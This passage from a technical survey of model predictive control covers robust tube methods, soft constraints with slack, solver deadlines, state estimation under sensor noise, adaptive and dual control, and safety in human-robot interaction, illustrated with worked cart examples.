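
where τ is the largest deviation from the plan, μ measures how strongly the dynamics curve, and W is the largest effect of the disturbance. The bound is circular, because a wider tube allows a larger error, which requires a wider tube. Suppose the cart's feedback cancels everything except this error. Then τ has to satisfy τ = μτ² + 0.2. For μ = 0.5, the smallest solution is about 0.225, so the planned position has to stay below about 9.77. For μ above 1.25 there is no solution, and this feedback can't keep the cart in any tube.

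Leeman and colleagues optimize the plan, the feedback and the tube's size together. Each input is a planned value plus corrections for earlier disturbances, which the controller can infer from the measured states. Many older methods fix the feedback in advance, which can limit performance and requires computations that scale badly to large systems.

They prove that if the first problem has a solution, every later problem has one, and the system respects all its limits for every disturbance within the bounds. The theorem assumes that the state can be measured, that the error bound is correct, and that the terminal controller keeps the system in the terminal set despite disturbances. The proof again reuses the old plan. A plan starting from the newly measured state would have a different linear model, for which the old tube might be wrong, so they keep the old planned trajectory and treat the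 disturbance that has just occurred as a known offset from it.

The reported tests support the method, but less strongly than the theorem does. A simulation of a pole balanced on a cart used the complete formulation, and the computed tubes stayed within the limits. However, μ was estimated by sampling, which can miss the point where the dynamics curve most. In the more realistic test, a simulated rocket with 17 state variables and steerable thrust landed upright without breaking any limit. Its controller was simplified, with μ set to zero and both the terminal conditions and the offset from the old plan left out. The landing is therefore evidence that the simplified controller works well, but the theorem doesn't cover that controller.

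Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, run a faster version on a graphics processor. It takes about 20 milliseconds on average for walking robots with 61 and 75 state variables, and a real four-legged robot crossed an obstacle field without a collision. The method has a similar gap, however, because it doesn't formally bound the linearisation error. Fang and Chou note that the error could be bounded, but this would make the controller more cautious.

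The proof can also break when a controller uses one model to predict the next step, another to predict two steps ahead, and so on. After the system moves one step, what was a two-step prediction becomes a one-step prediction, which comes from a different model. The two models may disagree, so the old plan may no longer look safe. The controller in *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (Steffen and Cannon, 2026) checks for this before solving the optimization problem and, if necessary, falls back on the sets of predicted states it certified earlier.

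### Soft constraints

If the planning problem has no solution, the controller has no input to apply. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that engineers should expect this when a linear controller runs a nonlinear system, and will then need a backup controller. The common alternative is to soften the limit. The designer replaces x ≤ 10 with x ≤ 10 + s, where s ≥ 0 is a slack variable, and adds a penalty on s to the objective function. The problem then has a solution unless other constraints make it infeasible.

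With slack, the two-step problem has a solution for the vehicle at position 8 with speed 2. The solver reports success, but the planned positions are 10 and then 11, so the vehicle passes the limit with a slack of 1.

The type of penalty also matters. Suppose the cost is (x − 12)², which is lowest at x = 12. If the penalty is 100s², the best position is about 10.02, a small but avoidable violation. If the penalty is 4s or more, the best position is exactly 10. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) describes the general result that, with a large enough linear term in the penalty, the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one can be solved.

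Such a penalty preserves a hard guarantee only if a separate proof shows that the hard-constrained problem always has a solution. The slack then stays at zero unless an assumption fails, for example when a gust exceeds its assumed bound. A controller that needs slack to keep its problem solvable has no hard guarantee, because it allows violations at a finite penalty, like the POMDP agents with crash penalties.

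A designer can easily soften a hard limit without noticing. *Flexible development and evaluation of machine-learning-supported optimal control and estimation methods* (2022) presents HILO-MPC, a toolbox that automatically adds slack variables with a quadratic penalty when the user selects soft constraints. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) proves that slack never invalidates its probabilistic guarantee, but when the slack is above zero, the guarantee applies to the widened limit. If the cart's wall is at 10 and the slack widens the limit to 10.5, the guarantee doesn't rule out hitting the wall.

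Leeman and colleagues compared their rocket controller with one that had the same dynamics, limits and cost but softened the limits with slack. The slack version clearly exceeded safety-critical limits and oscillated strongly. Softening the state limits may not even prevent infeasibility, because a disturbance can still put a hard terminal set out of reach, as *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) points out.

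### Deadlines and the time between samples

The proofs assume that the solver delivers a valid plan on time. The rocket controller has 50 milliseconds per step. On a laptop, Leeman and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds for one iteration of their solver with a horizon of 15 steps, about 60 with 30 steps, and about 134 with 40 steps, so the two longer horizons missed the deadline. On a processor built for use in space, the slowest part of the computation took 2.8 seconds with only 10 steps.

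Leeman and colleagues, like Fang and Chou, save time by running a single iteration per step and improving the plan further at the next one. An unfinished plan may slightly violate the true nonlinear constraints. One remedy, based on the proof of recursive feasibility, is to check the new plan and use the old one with its extra input if the new plan is late or breaks a limit. A robust controller must also keep the old feedback running. Benders and colleagues warn against following an old plan without feedback, because the robot then ignores changes in its own state and its surroundings. They recommend stopping the robot and finding out why the solver failed.

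A discrete plan also checks the limits only at certain moments. Suppose a car is at 9.8 metres, moving forward at 1 metre per second, and brakes at a constant 2 metres per second squared. One second later it is back at 9.8 metres, rolling backwards. A controller that checks once per second finds no violation, but halfway through that second the car was at 10.05 metres. If the acceleration never exceeds a, the position between two checks can exceed the higher of the two checked positions by at most ah²/8, where h is the time between them. For this car, that bound is 25 centimetres with one check per second and less than a millimetre with 20.

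Disturbances also act between samples. Benders and colleagues therefore add a feedback controller that runs faster than the planner, and they calculate the tube in continuous time. If disturbances push the robot off its plan at a rate of at most w̄, and the feedback shrinks deviations at a rate ρ, the deviation never exceeds w̄/ρ. If w̄ is 0.3 metres per second and ρ is 1.5 per second, a margin of 20 centimetres is always enough. *Safe-by-Design* (2025) also proves in continuous time that a system that starts in the safe set stays there, including between samples.

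## What must hold when model predictive control has to estimate the state?

The simplest way to run MPC without an exact measurement is to plan from the best estimate as if it were the true state, which is called certainty equivalence. The guarantee from the previous section then no longer holds, no matter how good the estimate is on average.

Suppose the cart's position sensor reads y = x + e, where the error e is between −0.3 and 0.3. The disturbance w is still within 0.2, the input u within 1, and the wall at 10. A robust controller that allows for w but not for e keeps its planned positions at or below 9.8. If the sensor reads 9.5 when the cart is at 9.8, the controller plans a move to 9.8 and applies an input of 0.3. Because the plan started from the wrong position, the cart ends up at 10.1 with no disturbance, or at 10.3 with the worst one.

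Recursive feasibility fails too. Suppose the cart is at 9.5, the reading is exact and the plan again leads to 9.8. A gust of 0.2 carries the cart to 10, which is still allowed. If the next reading is 0.3 too high, it is 10.3. The new plan must start within 0.2 of that reading, so at 10.1 or above, but no planned position may exceed 9.8. The planning problem therefore has no solution, although the cart has not broken its limit.

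One response is to make the estimator so fast that its error vanishes before it matters. Findeisen, Imsland and colleagues (2003), in *Output feedback stabilization of constrained systems with nonlinear predictive control*, combine nonlinear MPC with high-gain observers, which are estimators that react very strongly to new readings. These estimators also follow the errors in those readings. Sui, Feng and Hovd, in *Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems via Moving Horizon*, expect such methods to be of little practical value when there is noise.

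### A margin for the estimate and a margin for the plan

For linear systems, the standard remedy is to bound the error in the state estimate and plan for the estimate instead of the true state. This method comes from Mayne, Allgöwer and colleagues (2006), in *Robust output feedback model predictive control of constrained linear systems*.

Suppose the system follows next x = Ax + Bu + w, with readings y = Cx + e. A Luenberger observer updates the estimate x̂ by combining the model's prediction with a correction:

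next x̂ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

The matrix L determines how strongly the observer reacts when the reading differs from the one it expected. Subtracting this equation from the true dynamics gives the estimation error ε = x − x̂:

next ε = (A − LC)ε + w − Le

The input cancels out, so the estimation error does not depend on what the controller does. If the designer chooses L so that A − LC shrinks errors over time, and w and e are bounded, there is a set E that the error never leaves once inside.

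The second bound limits the distance between the estimate and the plan. The estimate follows the model except for the correction term, L(Cε + e). Since ε and e are both bounded, the controller can treat this term as a bounded disturbance on the estimate. The tube method for a known state then applies with the estimate in place of the state, and gives a tube around the plan that is certain to contain the estimate.

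The true state is the planned state plus the estimate's deviation from the plan plus the estimation error. The designer therefore shrinks the state limits by the tube, which bounds the deviation, and by E, which bounds the error. The designer also shrinks the input limits by the largest correction the feedback may make.

Sui and colleagues prove for a closely related controller that if the initial error is in E and the first planning problem has a solution, every later problem has one, and the true state and input stay within their limits for all disturbances and sensor errors within the bounds. This controller's margins start small and grow along the plan, whereas the 2006 method applies the full margin from the first step. The online computation is about as hard as in ordinary MPC. Raković, Findeisen and colleagues (2009) extended the 2006 method to use an error set that changes over time,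 which is useful when the first estimate is poor because the margin can shrink as the estimate improves.

### What a noisy sensor costs the cart

For the cart, the controller can use the raw reading as its estimate, so the estimation error is at most 0.3. Smoothing the readings would not improve this bound. If the noise is random, an observer that averages each reading with the model's prediction has a smaller error on most steps. However, its guaranteed bound is 0.5, because earlier errors and disturbances carry over into later estimates.

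As before, z is the planned position and v the planned input. With full correction, the controller cancels the whole difference between the reading and the plan:

u = v − (y − z)

next x = x + v − (x + e − z) + w = next z + w − e

The cart is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 from its plan, and the planned position must stay at or below 9.5.

The sensor error takes up even more of the input. The correction y − z contains the previous disturbance and both the previous and current sensor errors, so it can reach 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. This leaves only 0.2 for the planned input. The sensor error counts twice because the controller has to undo the effect of one bad reading using another, which may be wrong in the opposite direction. If the sensor error can reach 0.4, the correction can reach 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1, which leaves nothing for the planned input.

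The controller can react less strongly and cancel only half the difference:

u = v − ½(y − z)

next deviation = ½ × deviation − ½e + w

The largest deviation D satisfies D = ½D + 0.15 + 0.2, so D is 0.7 and the planned position must stay at or below 9.3. The correction is at most ½(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the plan.

| Sensor error at most | Correction | Planned position at most | Planned input within |
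|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | full | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | half | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | full | 9.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | half | 9.2 | 0.4 |

With a sensor error of up to 0.3, a plan that covers 9 units of track needs 45 steps with full correction and 18 with half. The cart with half correction is faster, but it has to stop further from its work at the wall.

These margins are conservative because they cover the worst combination of errors, which is rare. If w and e were independent and uniformly distributed, the fully corrected cart would be more than 0.4 past its planned position in only about 2% of steps, but a hard constraint must hold in those steps too.

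Some of the conservatism arises because the general recipe adds the two bounds as if they were unrelated. Under full correction, the reading can be 0.8 from the plan and the cart 0.3 from the reading, so the recipe gives a total of 1.1 and a limit of 8.9 instead of 9.5. But the reading can be 0.8 above the plan only if it is 0.3 too high, which puts the cart 0.5 above the plan. For half correction, the recipe gives a position limit of 8.1 and an input limit of 0.2, compared with the true 9.3 and 0.5. The growing margins of Sui and colleagues recover part of this loss near the start of the plan. They are 1.1 for the first position, 1.5 for the second and 1.7 for the third, and approach 1.9.

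### Keeping every position that fits the data

A fixed error set has to cover the worst sequence of readings, even when the actual readings are much more informative. At every step, set-membership estimation instead calculates the set of states consistent with the data so far and the error bounds.

In an earlier example, an input of 0.5 took the cart from somewhere between 8.5 and 9 to somewhere between 8.8 and 9.7. Suppose the sensor then reads 9.6, which means the cart is between 9.3 and 9.9. Combining the two ranges puts the cart between 9.3 and 9.7. To be sure of stopping short of the wall, the controller can now apply an input of up to 10 − 9.7 − 0.2 = 0.1. With the reading alone, it would have to assume that the cart might be at 9.9 and back away by at least 0.1.

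If the current set is X, the rule for the next one is

X′ = all positions x′ for which some x in X and some w within 0.2 give x′ = x + u + w, and for which y − x′ is within 0.3

This is the rule for updating a belief support, written for a continuous system. The first condition corresponds to a transition with positive probability, and the second to an observation with positive probability. If the distributions of the disturbance and sensor error cover exactly these ranges, X is the support of the cart's belief, apart from boundary points.

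The two methods differ in how they compute and use these sets. A finite model has finitely many supports, so an algorithm can represent each one exactly and work out which action is safe after every possible observation. In a continuous system with several variables, the exact set can become more complicated with every reading. Engineers therefore enclose it in a simpler shape that must contain every possible state but may also contain impossible ones. Tube MPC with a fixed error set also requires one plan that is safe for every error in the set, even if the next reading would rule out most of them.

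### Estimating from a window of readings

Moving-horizon estimation also uses past readings, but it looks for the single history that fits them best. Sui and colleagues use it in place of a Luenberger observer. At each step, their estimator takes the last few readings and inputs, and chooses the starting state that minimises

the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted readings + μ × the squared distance from the earlier estimate of that starting state

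The weight μ determines how much the estimator relies on its past estimates. The estimator then runs the model forward from the chosen state to get the current estimate. When a new reading arrives, the oldest one is dropped, so the problem doesn't grow. For a linear system with a suitable μ, the estimation error again stays within a fixed set E, which the controller can use to tighten its constraints.

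An example that Sui and colleagues take from Mayne and colleagues shows why a window of readings is useful. The system has a position and a speed, which must both stay between −50 and 3, but the sensor measures only their sum, with an error of up to 0.05. It takes two readings to separate them, because the change between readings gives the speed, apart from the effects of noise and disturbances.

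In *MHE in Output Feedback Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems via IQCs*, Guo and Streif (2025) prove that a nonlinear system controlled using estimated states is input-to-state stable if the estimation window is longer than a bound they calculate. This means that the effect of the starting error dies out and bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. The proof assumes that the existing controller would stabilise the system if it knew the true state, and that the system is robustly detectable. Roughly, robust detectability means that when the disturbances fade and the readings of the true system and the model agree, the two states must also converge, despite an unknown nonlinear part in the true system.

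In their example, a sensor measures only one of the system's two state variables, with an error of up to 0.1. The theory requires a window of more than about 12 steps, and they use 15. Their estimator brought the system close to its target with almost no remaining estimation error, and clearly outperformed a standard version that ignored the unknown part. But the example has no limits on the state, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the state would stay within any. An error bound of this kind could provide the first half of the remedy for a hard limit, but a designer would still have to build the tube.

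### When the model's parameters are unknown

Set-membership estimation can also narrow down the model. Suppose an input u moves the cart by bu, where the motor strength b is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the position sensor is exact. The controller applies an input of 1 and the cart moves 1.3. Since the disturbance is at most 0.2, b must be between 1.1 and 1.2. For a planned input of 0.5, the uncertainty in the predicted movement due to b falls from ±0.1 to ±0.025.

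*Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (Dey and Bhasin, 2025) studies linear systems in which both the parameters and part of the state are unknown. An adaptive observer estimates the two together. The planner computes an inner tube for the estimated state, and adding the set of possible estimation errors gives an outer tube that contains the true state. Dey and Bhasin assume that the parameters, disturbances and initial estimation error lie in known bounded sets, that suitable tube shapes and terminal sets exist, and that a single feedback rule stabilises every system in the parameter set. Under these assumptions, they prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, all later ones do, and the true state stays within its constraints.

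Their main example has four state variables, two of them measured, with disturbances of up to 2. Every state variable has to stay within 40 of zero. The initial estimate is wrong by up to 8, and one variable starts exactly at its limit. The simulated system stayed within all limits and settled near zero. However, the uncertain parameters were already well known at the start. Three of the four had ranges narrower than 1% of their size. Each step also took almost a second on a fast laptop processor, which is too slow to control many machines.

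If the parameters are very uncertain, there may be no single feedback rule that stabilises every possible system. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes*, require only that each possible system has its own stabilising rule. They use set-membership estimation to shrink the sets of possible parameters and initial states, and recompute the tube and margins as the sets shrink. The true values stay in the sets at every step if they were in them at the start.

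Shrinking the sets only loosens the margins, so it cannot make an old plan unsafe. But changing the best guess of the parameters also changes the model the planner predicts with, which could make the old plan unsafe. If a new guess fails a compatibility condition, or if the new planning problem has no solution, the controller therefore returns to the previous guess, for which a solution must exist. This fallback is the main step in the proof that every later planning problem has a solution.

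The 2026 example had two state variables, only one of them measured, and disturbances of up to 0.1. Both initial estimates were off by 8. The true state stayed in the outer tube and within its limits, and the tube visibly shrank over the first few steps. Once the controller had learned enough, it outperformed the same controller without learning. The sets can gain corners with every update, so Dey and Bhasin suggest that the controller stop updating them when they become too complex.

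Both versions allow part of the state to be hidden but assume exact readings of the measured variables. Handling a sensor error like the cart's would require a further bound in both the estimator and the tube.

### Uncertainty that depends on the plan

A fixed bound on the disturbance describes some errors poorly. If the cart's wheels can lose up to 10% of each movement, the loss is at most 0.1 for an input of 1 but 0.02 for an input of 0.2. A fixed bound would have to be 0.1 at every step. Errors can also depend on the past, as with a delay or a vibration that the model leaves out.

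An integral quadratic constraint describes such errors by an inequality between the signals that enter and leave the unknown part of the system. In a simple case, the sum of squares of the outgoing signal is at most g² times the sum of squares of the incoming one. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints*, use this description to calculate the tube while planning. Their bound c on the prediction error grows with the planned signal q into the unknown part:

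next c = ρ²(c + μ(q² + d²))

Here d is the bound on disturbances and sensor noise, μ is a constant from the controller design, and ρ is below 1, so old errors fade. A gentler plan has a smaller q and needs a smaller margin, so the planner can choose a vigorous plan far from the limits or a gentle one close to them.

At every step, the controller also chooses how far to move from its previous prediction towards the new estimate. The proof relies on the controller's option to keep the previous prediction and its error bound, which ensures that a new reading can never make the planning problem unsolvable. Schwenkel and colleagues assume that the true uncertainty satisfies the inequality, that d and the initial error bound are correct, and that the feedback and terminal set meet conditions a designer can check in advance. The theorem then guarantees that every later planning problem has a solution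 if the first one does, that the system respects its limits, and that it is input-to-state stable.

In simulation, the method's total cost was 1,415, compared with 1,676 and 1,510 for two earlier methods. Each step took 129 milliseconds on average, longer than with either earlier method. The controller measured the state exactly and used its observer only to track the unknown part of the system. The example therefore shows that the tubes are less conservative, but it does not test the method with a noisy sensor.

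### Nonlinear robots

Benders and colleagues develop their controller for mobile robots in stages, starting with exact measurements, then adding disturbances and finally measurement noise. The robot's dynamics may be nonlinear, provided they do not change abruptly, and the controller describes the free space between obstacles by regions with straight edges. The reference path must also stay within tightened limits, away from the edge of the free space, because the robot can follow it only approximately. Generating such a path is difficult, so Benders and colleagues leave it to a separate planner.

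The effect of measurement noise is easy to calculate for a robot that can set its speed directly. In the earlier example, the feedback shrank deviations at a rate of 1.5 per second, and the margin for disturbances was 20 centimetres. If the position estimate can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the feedback steers towards a point up to 10 centimetres from the plan, and the margin grows to 30 centimetres. Corrections may also use up to 1.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.6 metres per second of the robot's speed.

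### When a bound is wrong

The theorems about hard limits differ in their details, but they share five conditions:

- The initial estimation error lies in the assumed set. Each later error bound builds on the one before it, so a wrong start can invalidate all of them.
- Disturbances and sensor errors stay within their bounds at every step.
- The model contains the true system, which means that some allowed combination of parameters and disturbances reproduces what the system does.
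- The readings reveal enough of the state to keep the estimation error bounded. If the cart's position sensor stopped working, the possible error would grow by 0.2 per step, and no fixed margin would last.
- The first planning problem has a solution under the tightened limits.

A designer can check the last condition by running the solver, and can usually test observability from the model. The other three are claims about the real world that data can refute but never prove.

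Suppose one of the cart's readings is 0.5 too low, but the assumed bound is 0.3. With full correction and a planned position of 9.5, the cart moves to 10 without a gust and to 10.2 with the worst gust. It returns to its tube after the next reading if that reading is within the bound and the cart has enough input left for a larger correction.

Set-membership estimation can carry the mistake into later estimates. Suppose the possible positions before the reading are again 8.8 to 9.7, and the cart is at 9.6. A reading of 9.1, which is 0.5 too low, allows only positions up to 9.4, so the estimator rules out the true one. An input of 0.4 now passes the controller's safety check, and with a gust of 0.2 the cart ends up at 10.2. Even an exact reading of 10.2 doesn't expose the error. The prediction puts the cart at 10 at most and the reading puts it at 9.9 at least, so the estimated range is 9.9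 to 10. Only a reading above 10.3 would leave no possible position and show that some assumption is false. As with an empty belief support, this warning may come after the accident.

A wider bound makes such failures less likely but reduces performance, and for the fully corrected cart a bound of 0.4 already leaves no input for the task. If the sensor error is Gaussian, no finite bound is wide enough, because every position is consistent with every reading. The set of possible positions is then the whole line, and no plan can satisfy the tightened limits.

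The designer then has to go back to probabilities. Suppose the disturbance is still within 0.2, but the sensor error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each reading has about a 0.05% chance of being off by more than 0.35, so the chance of at least one such error in 100 readings is at most about 5%. A fully corrected cart designed for errors of up to 0.35 can plan positions up to 9.45 and inputs within 0.1. It has at least about a 95% chance of staying behind the wall for the whole run, so the constraint is now a chance constraint rather than a hard one.

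Keeping the same 5% over 1,000 readings requires a bound of about 0.41. Full correction would then need slightly more than the entire input range, but half correction still works, with planned positions up to about 9.19 and inputs within about 0.39.

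## Can a controller seek information without breaking its limits?

The controllers in the previous section use whatever their sensors reveal, but they don't choose inputs to gain information. An optimal POMDP policy chooses actions to gain information whenever doing so raises the expected total reward, which is why the agent in the tiger problem listens before it opens a door.

An MPC controller that plans a fixed sequence of inputs misses this benefit, even if it replans at every step. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can also wait, with zero reward and no new information, and the task ends when it opens a door. A fixed plan must specify the door in advance, so opening it has an expected reward of −45 however often the agent listens first. Listening only lowers the total, so the best fixed plan is to wait. The belief is still 0.5 for each side at the next step, so the controller waits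 again, and it continues this way forever, earning nothing. An agent that listens until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other listens about 2.7 times on average and then opens the correct door 97% of the time. Its expected total reward is about 4, without discounting.

The fixed plan leaves out the agent's ability to react to what it observes. A planner can include that ability by optimising over policies, which map future measurements to future inputs. *A dual-control effect preserving formulation for nonlinear output-feedback stochastic model predictive control* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and Diehl, 2022) points out that such a planner explores exactly as much as its objective and constraints make worthwhile.

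### The dual effect

An input has a dual effect if it can change how uncertain the controller will later be about something hidden. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) uses a formal definition in which the input must have a nonzero probability of affecting either the variance (or a higher central moment) of a hidden number or the entropy of a hidden category. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the categories.

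Some problems have no dual effect. If the cart's position sensor is equally accurate everywhere, an input shifts the true and estimated positions by the same amount, so no input improves the estimate. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Sehr and Bitmead (2017) give linear systems with Gaussian noise as a case where the optimal policy does not probe.

If the cart's motor strength is unknown, the input affects how much the controller learns. With a strength between 0.8 and 1.2, an input of 0.1 moves the cart by 0.08 to 0.12, a difference that a gust of up to 0.2 can easily mask. An input of 1 is much more informative because it moves the cart by 0.8 to 1.2. But at position 9, that input and a gust could carry the cart to 10.4, past the wall at 10. An input of −1 is just as informative and is safe, but it takes extra time.

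Exact dual control by dynamic programming is rarely practical. Implicit dual control approximates the exact problem while still accounting for how present inputs affect future knowledge. Explicit dual control leaves out that effect and adds something that encourages exploration, such as a reward for reducing uncertainty. Arcari, Hewing and colleagues note in *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty* (2019) that explicit methods usually need less computation but often explore the whole system, whether or not this helps the task.

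Their own implicit method is an example of task-directed exploration. In a simulation, an aircraft's elevator loses 75% of its effect at step 20, and the aircraft must change altitude by 50 metres at step 60. The controller plans 20 steps ahead. At step 40, when the altitude change enters its planning horizon, it starts moving the elevator vigorously. Within one step, the probability it assigns to a healthy elevator falls to 5%, the lowest value the design allows. A controller that learns only passively doesn't test the elevator enough in advance, so it reacts late and reaches the elevator's limits. The implicit method enforces limits on the inputs but not on the state.

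### Treating a patient whose disease stage is hidden

A computer can solve the dual control problem exactly for a POMDP of moderate size over a short horizon. Sehr and Bitmead use this to apply MPC to the belief, and illustrate it with a patient who has a three-stage disease.

In that example, an untreated patient moves from stage 1 to stage 2 with probability 0.2 per step and from stage 2 to stage 3 with probability 0.1. Stage 3 is permanent.

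| Decision | Effect on the disease | Probability of a correct result | Cost in stages 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the appointment | Progresses untreated | 1/3 (pure chance) | 0, 5, 5 |
| Schedule an appointment | Progresses untreated | 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Order a rapid test | None | 0.9 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Treat | Stage 2 returns to stage 1 with probability 0.75 and can't reach stage 3 | 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |

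The rapid test does not itself improve the patient's health, so it helps only by improving later decisions. Suppose stages 1 and 2 are equally likely. A rapid test that indicates stage 2 raises the probability of stage 2 to 95%. The same result from an appointment would raise it to only 57%, ignoring any disease progression. In simulation, the controller orders rapid tests to decide when to treat.

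*Tractable Dual Optimal Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Sehr and Bitmead, 2017) compares this with a controller that treats the most likely stage as certain. That controller never orders the rapid test, because under that assumption the test would provide no new information.

The performance guarantee limits the controller's expected long-run cost:

long-run cost ≤ J + η × α ÷ (1 − α)

J is the optimal expected cost over the planning horizon, and α is the discount factor. To find η, the designer needs a policy that satisfies the following condition for every belief, where N is the length of the horizon:

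α × expected terminal cost after one step ≤ expected terminal cost now − expected cost of the step + η ÷ αᴺ⁻¹

Roughly, the terminal cost has to fall enough at each step to offset that step's cost, and η covers any shortfall. The example uses a policy of always treating, with terminal costs of 0, 4 and 30 for the three stages. The largest shortfall occurs when a patient in stage 1 receives treatment, at a cost of 4, and still moves to stage 2. With α = 0.98, this gives η = 4 + 0.98 × 4 = 7.92. J is about 11.36, so the bound is about 400.

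One simulated run of 30 steps had a cost of 38.53, so the bound is very loose. It can be tightened because the condition concerns expected costs, and a treated patient in stage 1 moves to stage 2 with probability only 0.2. Using the expected cost instead of the worst case would lower η to 4 + 0.98 × 0.2 × 4, or about 4.78, and the bound to about 246.

This analysis leaves out constraints, but the general theory in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control* includes them. Sehr and Bitmead require each belief to give the safe states a probability of at least 1 − ε. They prove that the control problem is recursively feasible if, from every belief allowed at the end of a plan, some policy leads to another such belief after almost every possible measurement. These allowed beliefs form a terminal set, as in ordinary MPC, and for ε = 0 the set closely resembles the winning region of a shield.

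The controller is hard to compute because it needs the best decision for every belief. Sehr and Bitmead suggest approximating a continuous system by a POMDP small enough to solve. The resulting controller still probes the system for information, but a safety guarantee would cover only the approximate model, which may lack transitions that the real system can make.

### Predicting how good the estimate will be

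Messerer and colleagues keep the dual effect in a continuous system without computing a policy for every belief. Their planner evaluates a candidate plan as follows:

1. It simulates the planned inputs without noise to get a planned trajectory.
2. It approximates the dynamics and the sensor by a linear model around that trajectory.
3. It calculates how accurate a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise, would be at each future step.
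4. It assumes that each later input will include a correction proportional to the gap between the estimate and the plan, and calculates how far the true state is likely to stray.

The linear model depends on the trajectory, so a route through places with better measurements has a smaller predicted spread. The planner can therefore weigh a detour against the accuracy it adds.

The noise is Gaussian, so no plan can rule out a violation. Messerer and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the expected size of the violation. Suppose the cart's planned position is 9 and its predicted standard deviation is 1. Averaged over all outcomes, it overshoots the wall at 10 by 0.083, compared with 0.004 if the standard deviation is 0.5. Halving the uncertainty cuts the penalty by a factor of about 20, which can justify a long detour. But a large enough reward can still justify a violation. The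 only strict limit is on the first input, whose value the controller knows when applying it.

In their example, a robot has to go as far left as possible without crossing a boundary, and its measurements get less accurate the farther it is from a horizontal line. They ran 20 simulations with each of three controllers. The first ignored uncertainty, kept no distance from the boundary and often crossed it. The second allowed for uncertainty but planned a fixed sequence of inputs, and it went straight left and stopped well short of the boundary. The third, the dual controller, first steered towards the line, where it could locate itself accurately, and then needed a much smaller margin.

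The linear approximation becomes less accurate as uncertainty grows. It is therefore least reliable in the situations where exploration has the most to offer.

### Exploring for reward, not for safety

Guaranteeing hard limits requires bounded uncertainty. In *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020) assume a linear system whose state the controller measures exactly. The parameters are unknown but lie in a known set, and the disturbances are bounded. The controller narrows the parameter set by set-membership estimation.

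One controller design computes two tubes, or sets of predicted trajectories, for the same plan. The robust tube covers every parameter value that is still possible, and the limits apply to this tube. The smaller tube covers only the values predicted to remain possible after the next measurement, and it affects only the objective that the controller minimizes. An informative input shrinks the smaller tube, which lowers the objective. This favors exploration, but the controller can't relax a limit based on information it doesn't yet have.

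The controller predicts the next measurement from its best guess of the parameters. If the guess is wrong, the exploration may be wasteful, but the limits still hold because the robust tube doesn't depend on the guess. Parsi and colleagues prove recursive feasibility and show that the state and input always stay within their limits. The proof requires a single feedback rule that stabilises the system for every parameter value in the initial set, and a suitable terminal set.

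In a test of the method on a system with two state variables and two unknown parameters, passive learning gave a total cost of 6.04. Active exploration reduced the cost to 4.49 when the smaller tube covered two steps and to 4.21 when it covered five. With the two-step tube, the final set of possible parameters was about as large as under passive learning, but it was narrower in the parameter that affected the cost more. The average solving time rose from 0.04 seconds to about 0.9 seconds with the two-step tube and about 1 second with the five-step tube.

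The strict separation forces the controller to reject any plan that is safe only because a measurement will arrive in time to correct it.

### People whose intentions are hidden

When a self-driving car is about to overtake, its controller can't directly observe whether the driver ahead is paying attention or which lane the driver prefers. It can infer both by moving the car closer and observing the reaction. Hu and Fisac treat the positions and speeds of both cars as known, and represent attention by continuous hidden parameters and lane preference by a hidden category. They assume that people choose actions at random, with a higher probability of choosing those that serve their aims.

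The planner builds a scenario tree in which each branch represents a lane preference, a sampled level of attention and a sampled disturbance. During the first few steps, it calculates the updated belief after each possible reaction and chooses a separate input for each case. The reactions depend on the car's earlier inputs, so the planner can account for one manoeuvre revealing more than another. To limit the size of the tree, it stops branching and updating the belief from new observations in later steps.

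Hu and Fisac describe three ways to handle safety:

- **Robust:** An independent safety mechanism overrides the plan before a collision becomes unavoidable. It relies on the set of actions a person could take and not on the person's presumed intentions, so a wrong belief can't undermine it. The disturbances have to be bounded, whereas those in the planner's own model are Gaussian.
- **Probabilistic:** Chance constraints limit the probability of a collision.
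- **Soft:** The planner may break the limits at a penalty, so it always has a solution but no guarantee.

The robust option builds on *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), whose planner accounts for possible future overrides. An override such as emergency braking is safe but hurts driving performance, and a planner that ignores future overrides may keep driving into situations that trigger them. In simulated driving with human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, *SHARP*'s planner outperformed one that didn't anticipate overrides.

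The tests by Hu and Fisac used soft constraints. In one run, their car approached along the middle of the road, which helped it infer the driver's preference and left it room to escape. When the driver switched lanes, the car turned sharply and avoided a collision, while all the planners without a dual effect crashed. In another run, the car overtook in 6 seconds, while a planner that learned only passively was still stuck behind the other driver after 10 seconds. A planner with an explicit reward for information also had few collisions, but its driving cost was consistently higher.

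Across 100 trials per setting, the implicit method's collision rate stayed below 15% even with the least cautious settings. That is better than the passive planners, but far from meeting a hard limit. Each decision took an average of 0.48 seconds with one other person and 4 seconds with three, both longer than the 0.2-second time step.

### A backup plan and a budget

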